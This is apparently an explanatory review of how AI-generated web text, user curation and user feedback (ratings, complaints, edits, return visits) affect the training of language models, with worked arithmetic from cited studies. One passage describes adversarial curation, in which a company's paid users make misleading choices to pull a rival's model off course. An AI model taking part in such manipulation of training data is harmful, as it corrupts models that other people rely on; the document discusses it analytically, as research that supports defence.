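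Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, so the share of pages they flag can differ from the share written by AI. Suppose a detector catches half of all AI pages and flags 1% of human ones. If 20% of pages are AI-written, it flags 10% of all pages correctly and another 0.8% by mistake, for a total of 10.8%. Someone who knows both error rates can work back from 10.8% to 20%. Visokay and colleagues estimated the rate of false alarms from crawls made before 2022, when almost nobody published AI text, and the rate of misses from texts of known origin. Their narrow 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, accounts for uncertainty about the error rates, but it still depends on those test texts resembling the AI text that people publish.

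This correction probably explains much of the gap between their estimate and a lower one from the Pew Research Center. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages in July 2026. Pew used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but counted flagged pages without adjusting for errors. It sampled only English pages, which should have raised its figure, because AI text is more common in English than in other languages. A different threshold for what counts as AI text may also contribute to the gap.

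Both figures cover the whole web, including old pages. The share is much higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues flagged over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at articles in English and found that those written mainly by AI made up 35.9% of new articles within a year of the release and 48% within two years, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The share has stayed at about half since early 2025.

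False alarms can't explain the finding that half of all new articles are AI text. In Graphite's *Five Percent*, the three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of AI text has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year in the two years before. This is compatible with the plateau, because if half of the text added each month is AI text, its share of all text online keeps rising until it also reaches half.

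For training, it matters where AI text appears. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. They found AI text on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, compared with 11.6% on the most connected, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two least connected groups hold 70.5% of pages and account for 78.8% of the increase in AI text since 2021. They consist largely of sites for small businesses, clubs and individuals. These were never a major source of knowledge about subjects like chemistry, so models probably lose little knowledge when the owners stop writing the text themselves. But 11.6% is still a large share for the most connected sites.

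### Harder questions, and fewer of them

Machine-written text is not necessarily bad, and a forum with fewer posts may have better ones. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python, posted between 2020 and 2025. Advanced questions rose from 15% of the total to 53.8%, while basic ones fell from about a third to 6.7%. The code in the questions also became more complex, by a measure that doesn't rely on the AI's ratings.

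Advanced questions made up a larger share of the total, but their number probably still fell because the total shrank so much. If the Python shares held for the whole site, programmers asked about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 (15% of 109,120) and about 2,200 in December 2025 (53.8% of KIberblick's 4,166). This rough calculation implies a drop of over 80%. The average improved mainly because easy questions disappeared even faster.

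Han and colleagues also found that the drop in easy questions was concentrated in topics on which Stack Overflow already had the most material. This is fairly good news for training, because one more question about Python loops adds little to an archive that already has thousands. The decline is a bigger problem for new subjects, which have no older material to train on. People evidently still post questions that models can't answer, since questions about OpenAI's own programming interface, for example, rose from 0.008% of the accumulated total to 0.150%. But a site with a thousand questions a month will cover few new tools in any depth.

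The company makes a similar case for itself. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes its reply to reports of its death, which said that 64% of the developers in its survey visit less often for simple questions. The reply also said that developers report asking more advanced questions and coming to the site to verify AI answers.

Other evidence on quality is mixed. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes that posts received in the first six months. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a sister site for people who program for the Ethereum blockchain, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. The later questions more often included an error message or code, which helps people answer, but the typical wait for a first answer grew from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. The mix of topics did not shift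 toward those on which askers fare worse, so the idea that AI takes the easy questions and leaves the hard ones fits this site less well.

Researchers disagree about which users are leaving. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among novices and experts. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises work that found the decline mainly among newer users. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, as reported in The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). On the Ethereum site, experts left first. The most reputable users' share of accepted answers fell from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, too early for AI assistants to have caused it.

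Moderation seems to affect how much machine text gets into the archive, as Nettasinghe and Zhao assume when they include a gate in their equations. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers five days after its release, because they read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) counted 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore", in 3.8 million answers on 170 sister sites. By the second quarter of 2023, these words were about 14% above their earlier trend. They rose by about 29% relative to ordinary vocabulary on the third of sites where people had edited the smallest share of answers before ChatGPT, but didn't rise on the most edited third.

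Liu found that the pattern follows how often authors revise their own answers. Editing by others adds little, which weakens the idea that careful editors keep machine text out. Perhaps people who care enough to revise their answers are less inclined to paste in a chatbot's. Word counts can't confirm that, since they don't show who used a model.

### How repeated training loses information

Suppose an archive holds 100 documents, and one of them records a rare fact. A model learns the archive perfectly, so it mentions the fact in 1% of the documents it writes. It then writes 100 documents, and a second model trains only on those. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. In that case, the fact is missing from the second model's training data, so the model can't pass it on to a third. After ten such generations, the chance that the fact has been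 lost is more than 80%.

Random sampling alone caused this loss, since each generation copied its source as accurately as a random sample allows. The fact's share still averages 1% across runs, because it becomes more common in the runs where it survives, but individual runs lose variety. A bigger corpus helps with facts that appear many times but hardly with those that appear once. Even with a million documents, a fact that appears in only one has a 37% chance of being lost.

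Real models add errors of their own, since no model learns its corpus perfectly. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) described both effects and demonstrated them on a small language model. The researchers trained the model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new corpus, trained the next version on that corpus, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. This result made model collapse famous. It is less well known that the damage was minor when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every generation.

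The famous version therefore describes the web poorly, because new pages are added to old ones rather than replacing them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared the two cases in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* Errors kept growing when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stopped growing when the output was added to it. This held for small language models trained on children's stories and for generators of images and molecules. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they also proved that the error with accumulated data cannot exceed about 1.64 times that of the first generation.

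The rare fact shows where such a number comes from. Say that each batch of 100 documents adds one unit of random error (strictly, variance) to the fact's share. If every batch replaces the last, the errors pile up, to nearly ten units after ten generations. If the batches accumulate, the second batch is only half of the corpus and shifts the share half as far. Because variance goes with the square of the shift, it adds a quarter of a unit. The third batch adds a ninth, and so on:

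$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After ten generations the total is 1.55 units, and it barely changes after that. The original document also remains in the corpus, so the fact cannot disappear.

When data accumulates, each model has to train on more of it than the previous model did. Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, kept the amount of training fixed by drawing a sample from the accumulated data each time. Performance then got worse, but slowly and with no runaway decline.

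A more pessimistic paper, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025), proved for a form of regression that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving the model. This is a concern because 24% of pages contain AI text, but "collapse" in this sense can be mild. For example, if 1% of the examples overstate some quantity by 10, the average will be 0.1 too high, whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. Adding data stops reducing the error but doesn't increase it. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) counted eight definitions of the term in the research literature, which explains a good deal of the apparent disagreement.

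Runaway collapse is therefore unlikely for a developer who keeps the old human text. Persistent shared errors and ignorance of anything new are more plausible. The results on accumulation measure how well a model reproduces a world that stays the same, so they don't apply to a programming tool released next year. No old human text describes that tool, and models with no training data about it may write most of the early pages on it.

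### What checking adds

Synthetic text does less harm if someone removes the bad examples. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained models on generated solutions to a matrix problem and on generated news summaries. The unfiltered data made the models worse. The damage disappeared after a verifier selected the better examples, even though the verifier made mistakes. The idea is that someone who could not have written a sorting function can still run it to check whether it works.

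Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, found that repeatedly retraining a model on verified data brings early gains but then moves the model toward the verifier's judgments, even where they are wrong. Unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the gains level off and may reverse. The researchers proved this for linear regression and saw the same pattern in a small image generator. If users are the verifiers, their errors will limit the gains.

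### When users choose what the next model learns

People rarely publish everything a model gives them. They ask for several versions, keep the one they like and post that, so the AI text on the web has already passed through a selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, the 2024 paper by Ferbach and colleagues, gives a formula for how such choices change the next model. A user sees K candidate answers to the same prompt and picks one, and the next model learns to produce what users picked. If K is very large, the probability p of an answer x changes from round t to the next according to

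$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ over the model's answers}}$$

where r is the reward, a number for how much users like the answer. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by e to the power of its reward, then rescales so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model initially gives two answers, A and B, equally often, and users shown one of each pick A twice as often as B (a reward gap of 0.69). When users choose among very many candidates, each round doubles the ratio of A to B. With only two candidates, the ratio grows more slowly, because half of all pairs initially contain the same answer twice and leave the user no choice.

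| Rounds of retraining | A to B, very many candidates | A to B, two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 42 to 1 |

A third of users preferred B, but after ten rounds with many candidates, the model almost never gives it. The chance that two people asking the same question get different answers has fallen from 50% to about 0.2%. This shift has made users more satisfied on average and removed nearly all the model's variety.

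RLHF does something very similar. With the drift penalty λ set to 0.1, the best possible solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e to the power of ten times its reward, exactly as ten rounds of selection do in the left-hand column. The penalty puts a fixed limit on how far RLHF can shift these probabilities, whereas repeated retraining on users' choices keeps doubling the lead without limit.

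Suppose A is the Python answer that loses the order of a list, and users like it because it is shorter and works on their test. Then the wrong answer wins by 1,000 to 1. If users notice the fault and prefer B, selection removes the error just as efficiently. Over many rounds, it is enough for users to be slightly better than chance at recognising the correct answer. When 55% of them choose it over the wrong one, its lead grows by a factor of 1.22 each round (again with many candidates), to about 7 to 1 after ten rounds and 400 to 1 after thirty. At 45%, the wrong answer's lead grows at the same rate. So for each question, much depends on whether more than half of users choose the correct answer.

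Liu cites an experiment by Kabir and colleagues in which people compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with the accepted human ones. ChatGPT's answers were often wrong, but people still preferred them about a third of the time, usually for their style. That average is reassuring only if it holds for every question. If most people prefer a wrong answer to a particular question because of its style, selecting answers by preference would entrench the mistake.

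### Users who disagree, and users who cheat

Ferbach and colleagues assumed that all users share the same preferences. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, let the appeal of an answer vary from one judgment to the next. When there are very many candidates, the same kind of formula holds, but each answer's average appeal replaces e to the power of its reward. Using the average favours answers that a few people love. Suppose X has an appeal of 2 to everyone, while Y has an appeal of 1 to four fifths of people and 7 to the rest. Y's average appeal is 2.2, so it slowly replaces X, even though most people find X twice as appealing.

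Disagreement alone therefore doesn't preserve variety in their model. This may be partly because the model draws each candidate's appeal separately, as if a different person had scored each one. People with steady tastes, however, can preserve variety. For example, two equally large camps might choose from many candidates, one favoring A two to one and the other favoring B two to one. If A starts at 80%, its share falls to about 78% in the next round and keeps falling toward an even split. Fans of B are more likely to keep it in circulation when it is rare because each of them searches the candidates for it.

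Selection without an anchor is also fragile. Zhao and colleagues proved that a small change in what users like can completely change the final result. This also makes selection easy to manipulate. Suppose users are indifferent between A and B, but 2% of the people choosing always pick B because they work for someone who wants it to win. A's share shrinks by 2% per round, from 50% to under 7% after a hundred rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies similar attacks, in which a company has people make misleading choices to pull a rival's model away from what its real users want.

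Zhao and colleagues analyse the remedy of mixing in data from a fixed reference source in every round. If a fifth of the training data always comes from a source that contains A and B equally often, the 2% of cheats can push A down only to about 46%. In the earlier example, where users favour A two to one, A's share settles at about 82% rather than above 99.9%. Zhao and colleagues prove stability for a limited number of candidates only when the share of reference data is much larger, above half if users choose between two answers and higher still if they choose among more. Smaller shares may also work, as they do in these examples, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

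Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reference source be either a good estimate of real data or the model from before any selection. A developer would have to build either one from text that people had already written, so it would keep that text's variety and errors and become more outdated with every round.

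## How does use of a model become a training signal?

The formulas for selection assume that users pick an answer every time. In a real service, most people get a single answer, read it, and ask something else or leave. A developer who wants to learn from them has to interpret what they do, mainly by looking at five things.

| Source | What the developer records | How often | How soon | What it can reveal |
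|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | rarely | seconds to minutes | whether the user was pleased, but not why |
| Choice between two answers | the answer the user picks | when the developer asks and the user responds | at once | which answer the user prefers, though both may be wrong |
| Next message | the user's words | whenever the conversation continues, though most messages contain no verdict | seconds to minutes | often what was wrong |
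| Edit | the text or code the user ends up with | very often, in tools built into an editor | minutes to hours | a better answer, if the user knew one |
| Return visit | whether the user carries on or comes back | for every user | minutes to a week | whether people like using the product |

### A thousand labels from a million messages

A rating contains very little information. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that lets people rate a single answer or a whole conversation. A rating for the whole conversation doesn't even show which answer prompted it.

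Ratings are also rare. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DRIFT* that 1 to 3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and that these users often have extreme opinions. Few of them rate every answer, so the share of messages rated is presumably even lower.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to one answer in a thousand and never use the thumbs-down. The developer then gets 1,000 positive labels from a million answers, and the other 999,000 are unrated. If nine in ten of all the answers were good, about 899,000 of the unrated ones were good and 100,000 were bad. Treating silence as disapproval would mislabel about 90% of the unrated answers.

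Developers can get more out of these data with a classifier, a model that predicts whether a user will react to a given answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The classifier trains on both rated and unrated answers, labeled 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up and 0 if not. An answer labeled 0 may still be good, but if good answers get a thumbs-up twice as often as bad ones, the classifier can learn to score them higher, even though it predicts that either will probably get no reaction.

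User reactions become a poor training signal when something other than quality affects how often people react. Nie and colleagues found that users rarely rated a clarifying question but did rate the concrete answer that followed, so a classifier trained on these reactions scored wordy answers higher than useful questions. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between romantic role-play and requests for images, so the classifier could score the topic instead of the answer. They concluded that such classifiers were unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers for the model to imitate.

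Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who compared answers to prompts taken largely from real conversations. So a product with millions of users still relied mostly on paid judgments, but the users' conversations were useful as a source of prompts. When Meta trained on prompts from conversations with the latest model instead of its predecessors, a measure of how much people used the chatbots rose by 10.6%.

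A choice between two answers needs less interpretation than a rating because it can go directly into the formula for training a reward model. The developer also decides how often to ask users to choose, so the number of comparisons can grow faster than traffic. But each comparison requires generating a second answer and interrupts a user who wanted only one.

### Complaints are more common than praise

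Users who don't press feedback buttons can still express approval or disapproval in their next message. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify these messages in 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 17% were negative, for example pointing out an error, and 1% were positive. The other 82% expressed neither.

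At those rates, a million follow-up messages contain about 170,000 complaints and 10,000 expressions of approval. This is 180 times as many labels as in the ratings example, although the comparison leaves out users who never wrote back. Peng and colleagues read a sample of the neutral messages and found that 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The rest were questions about the answer, which might mean the user was interested or that the answer was unclear.

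Wang and colleagues turn complaints into preference pairs. The answer that drew the complaint is the worse one in the pair. The current model writes the better one after seeing the whole conversation, including the complaint and an instruction to improve. They then train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the reward model's formula without a separate reward model. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of how many times likelier training has made it.

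The method assumes, without checking the new answer, that a model will usually do better with feedback such as "this loses the order of my list" than without it. That seems reasonable for a specific complaint, but less so for "try again".

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 11,000 conversations that contained complaints. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Such judges tend to favour long answers, and when adjusted for length, the win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%. Most of that smaller gain came before the main method started, from a warm-up on 491 conversations in which a revised answer had satisfied the user. On WildBench, a set of difficult real requests, the warm-up had little effect, and training on the complaints accounted for most of the rise from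 48.7 to 51.7.

Training on praise did much worse in the same experiment. Another method treated answers that had satisfied users as better than the model's own, and after two rounds its win rate had fallen to 20.6%. The satisfying answers came from older versions of ChatGPT, so imitating them may have been a step back. Even the best answers from 2023 are poor targets for a better model, but complaints about old answers can still identify faults to avoid.

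### A reward model from real conversations

A reward model, unlike a set of preference pairs, can score answers to new prompts. Peng and colleagues built one without any paid comparisons. They sorted users' reactions into rejection (1), correction (2), engaged follow-up (3) and explicit satisfaction (4), and discarded the messages that remained neutral, which left about 186,000 labelled answers.

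Their reward model estimates the probability that a user's reaction y would exceed each level, and adds these up:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

For example, an answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 gets a score of 2.6. The model learns to rank satisfaction above engagement and engagement above a correction, without requiring the steps between them to be equal.

A small number of wrong labels made one reward model much worse at recognising correct refusals. Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find these complaints and correct the resulting labels, of which there were only 572. Without this step, the smaller of their two reward models recognised a correct refusal as the better answer in 28.5% of test cases, compared with 90.4% with it.

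With the corrections, the larger reward model picked the better answer in 69.7% of the hardest pairs on a test in which style often misleads, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On another standard test, RewardBench, it scored 86.0%, below the best conventional model's 95.1%. Peng and colleagues then used the larger reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B, whose average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. The largest gains were on open-ended requests, while the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 48.0 to 48.9.

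In a comparison of datasets of equal size, reactions from ten times as many people produced a better reward model. New users may therefore be more useful to a developer than extra messages from existing users.

### How a model can learn from a reply without a label

A user who writes "I said YES or NO only" has explained what was wrong, but the label "negative" leaves that explanation out. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train on the words themselves, called self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a bigger "teacher" model. In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model, but only the teacher has seen the user's reply.

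In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO as the answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user complains. The method then takes these steps:

1. It looks up the probability that the model gave each token of its answer, given the conversation up to that point.
2. It adds the complaint to the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer, and has the model score the same tokens again. The model doesn't write a new answer.
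3. It compares the two probabilities for each token.
4. It trains the model, without the complaint in view, to make tokens more likely if their probability rose and less likely if it fell.

The signal for token i is

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where x is the conversation, o is the user's reply, $y_i$ is the token and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the probability of "YES" rises from 0.80 to 0.88 once the model has seen the complaint, while the probability of a comma after it drops from 0.60 to 0.06. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The signal is about +0.1 for "YES" and −2.3 for the comma. Training therefore leaves the correct part of the answer almost alone and strongly discourages carrying on after it. A preference pair would instead mark the whole answer as the worse one, including the "YES".

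The method also handles messages without feedback fairly well. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the signal was close to zero for every token, because the question had nothing to do with the email. If this holds in general, the developer doesn't need to separate out the 82% of messages that are neutral.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a theoretical argument that self-distillation increases the user's hidden reward, meaning how much the user values an answer. It assumes that the model treats the reply as evidence in the way Bayes' rule prescribes:

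$$\pi(y \mid x, o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,p(o \mid x, y)$$

This assumption fits complaints badly. A user is far more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a long answer than after a bare "YES", so under Bayes' rule the complaint would make the long answer more probable, and training would reinforce the fault. The method presumably works because the model is prompted to use the message as guidance. The paper calls its assumptions idealised, and its experiments are better evidence for the method than its theorem.

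### What self-distillation improved

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. About 6,000 had no follow-up message, and the other 14,000 yielded around 50,000 interactions, each made up of the conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message. The researchers trained four small models on these interactions. The models rescored answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rather than their own.

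The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The hard prompts are mostly about mathematics and programming.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
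| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

All four models improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval, as one would expect from complaints about format and ignored instructions. The evidence that their knowledge improved is weak. Only Qwen3-8B gained more than 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro, and chance alone can easily move a score by 0.4 points on a test of about 12,000 questions. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain on AlpacaEval but got worse on the hard prompts.

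The last row of the table is closest to ordinary traffic. WildFeedback keeps only about 3% of WildChat. When Qwen3-8B was trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations, it improved roughly half as much on AlpacaEval and got worse on the hard prompts. A large service can discard 97% of its conversations and still have many left, but its supply of useful feedback is much smaller than its traffic suggests.

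Imitating the answers in the dataset can't explain the gains. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to copy those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

Learning a user's preferred style took very little data. After the model was trained on 50 interactions with a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers, a judge preferred it to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. This is useful for an assistant that serves one person, but it could make one person's taste the default in a model shared by everyone.

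In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by splitting each user reply into parts. Suppose the user with the Python list writes that the code loses the order, asks for comments in the code, and wants to know what a tuple is. Keeping the order was part of the original task, so every correct answer needs that fix. The comments are an optional refinement, and the question about tuples gives no information about how the answer should change. Their system makes only the fixes part of the model's default behaviour, and a separate component learns when to apply the refinements.

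Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to sort the parts of users' follow-ups in real conversations. Even after Peng and colleagues' filtering, it classed about 19% as fixes, 43% as optional and 38% as unusable. So most of what users ask for in a follow-up is not a correction of a mistake.

They also tested plain self-distillation on MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users. This method raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 49.2 to 49.6 but lowered that of the 14-billion-parameter Ministral3 from 49.8 to 48.7. Splitting the feedback raised Qwen3-8B to 55.9 and Ministral3 to 53.2. But the simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real people. After training on real conversations, both models followed instructions better and scored about the same as before on MMLU-Pro.

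Repeated training may be a further problem. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that self-distillation on mathematics got significantly worse when the training data changed from one stage to the next, and generalised less well than reinforcement learning that rewards whole answers. In those experiments the teacher had seen a correct solution instead of a user's message, so the result may not apply to training on user messages. But a live service's data also changes over time, because what people ask about keeps changing.

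### Learning from what users keep

When a user edits a model's output, the edit can show the model's developer what the user wanted. If a Python user replaces `list(set(items))` with `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, the developer learns the preferred code without a rating or complaint.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses programmers' finished code to train CodeBuddy, a Tencent assistant that suggests code as they type. Each time CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, the system notes the code just before and after the cursor. It tracks changes between those two points until the programmer moves on, which takes minutes to hours, and then records the code that is there. A second language model shortens this code to the part that would have been useful at the time of the suggestion, and filters remove unsafe or broken code. The system then trains the assistant to produce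 the remaining code directly.

The supply of final code is large. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who averaged 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million requests a day. One rating per thousand requests would yield 2,700 ratings a day, whereas nearly every request produces some final code. Dong and colleagues needed only 50,000 carefully selected examples for their main training.

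Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. Part of this increase may come from the assistant learning when to withhold suggestions, which it was partly trained to do. If programmers accept 26 of 100 suggestions and the assistant learns to withhold 25 of the others, the acceptance rate rises to about 35% even if the code is no better. The share of all code that came from the assistant also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so withholding suggestions can't explain all of the improvement. This smaller increase is probably a better measure of how much more useful the assistant became.

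A user's final code, like a thank-you, is only as reliable a signal as the user's judgment, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that programmers sometimes settle for a quick workaround. Still, people who need their code to run have more reason to check it than people asked for a rating.

### Return visits judge a whole model

Return visits are the easiest signal to collect, but their cause is the hardest to identify. Nie and colleagues recorded whether a user replied within ten minutes and trained a classifier to predict this. To measure longer-term behaviour, they ran week-long experiments in which randomly chosen users got a new model while others kept the old one. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased use. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much active users used them.

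An experiment like this compares two models as a whole. It doesn't identify which of millions of answers brought people back, so Meta could use it to choose between versions but not to label individual answers. Coming back is also a poor sign that an answer was correct, since the Python user who returns the next day because the customers are in the wrong order also counts as engaged.

### Which conversations developers can use

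Developers can't train on everything that passes through their services. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out. Sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and turning it off excludes only new conversations from training, as OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains.

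GitHub, which Microsoft owns, adopted a similar policy for its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 it would train on inputs, outputs and code snippets from Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. The data also include file names and users' feedback, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. GitHub told users that real-world data improves its models, and that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates.

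Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API (which lets other companies' software use its models) unless the customer opts in. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* explains that an organisation's data stay confidential and belong to the customer. GitHub likewise doesn't train on data from Copilot Business and Enterprise. Companies on these plans may handle clients' files or unreleased code that they would not want a model to learn from.

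Some organisations restrict how their staff use consumer accounts. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars the use of personal Copilot plans on institutional code unless the user has turned off training and obtained written approval.

These rules can make usable feedback grow more slowly than queries. Suppose a service receives 60 million consumer messages and 40 million business messages a month, and a fifth of consumer messages come from people who have opted out. The developer can train on the other 48 million consumer messages. If total traffic doubles to 80 million consumer messages and 120 million business messages, the usable number rises by only a third, to 64 million. Usable feedback would keep pace with total traffic if both kinds of traffic grew at the same rate.

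The excluded traffic is probably also some of the most informative, since it comes from people doing their jobs, who often know the subject and are affected by the result. Companies can partly make up for its loss by learning from their own staff, as Microsoft and Tencent did. This gives them expert feedback, but the amount depends on how many employees they have rather than how many customers.

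## Does more feedback keep making a model better?

Some of a developer's labels will be wrong, however it collects them. More labels can make up for some kinds of error but not others.

### What random errors cost

Suppose many users compare answers A and B, and B is slightly better. Count a vote for B as +1 and a vote for A as −1, so that careful voters would produce a small positive average, m. If a share e of the votes flips at random, the average shrinks to (1 − 2e)m, because each flip takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. The chance variation in an average of n votes stays at about 1/√n. So n noisy labels separate B from A only as well as a smaller number of clean ones:

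$$n_{\text{clean}} \approx n\,(1-2e)^2$$

At an error rate of e = 0.1, this formula gives the 64% that Subramanyam and colleagues derived. At e = 0.3 it gives 16%, so a developer needs about six times as many labels as it would if they were all correct. At e = 0.4 the developer needs 25 times as many. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 73% of the time. If each pair had one right verdict and the labelers erred independently, each labeler was wrong about 16% of the time, and each label was worth a little under half of an error-free one.

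A popular service can make up for these losses by collecting more labels. A set ten times as large as a clean one is still slightly more useful when a third of its labels are wrong.

But more feedback can't correct an error that most users share. If 55% of users prefer the wrong answer, a majority vote among 101 randomly chosen users picks the right one about 16% of the time, and a vote among 1,001 picks it less than 0.1% of the time.

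### More of the same questions

Growing demand also brings mostly familiar requests. Suppose one request in ten is for help with an email, one in a million is about a certain rare drug, and users rate one answer in a thousand. A billion requests then yield 100,000 ratings of email answers and one rating of an answer about the drug. Another billion requests would add 100,000 more email ratings but only one more for the drug.

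In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) measured how much variety matters when training a reward model for mathematics. They had 11,000 questions and up to 40 solutions to each. A set of all the questions with 5 solutions each is the same size as a set of an eighth of the questions with 40 solutions each. For sets of equal size, having more questions consistently gave a better reward model than having more solutions per question. The reward model also kept improving almost linearly as they added questions.

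Their labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so this isn't a test of users' opinions. The result still suggests that a developer should discard much of its feedback about emails and keep nearly all of its feedback about the drug. Useful feedback then grows with the variety of requests, which probably grows much more slowly than traffic.

### More prompts with the same judge

Hou and colleagues also studied the later stage, in which the reward model scores a language model's new answers. They collected over 200,000 prompts covering chat, mathematics and code, and trained models with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. The reward rose throughout training, but scores on most reasoning tests rose quickly at first and then hardly changed. The 9-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests rose from 50.7 to between 52.0 and 53.9, depending on the reward model, the training algorithm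 and the number of answers sampled per prompt.

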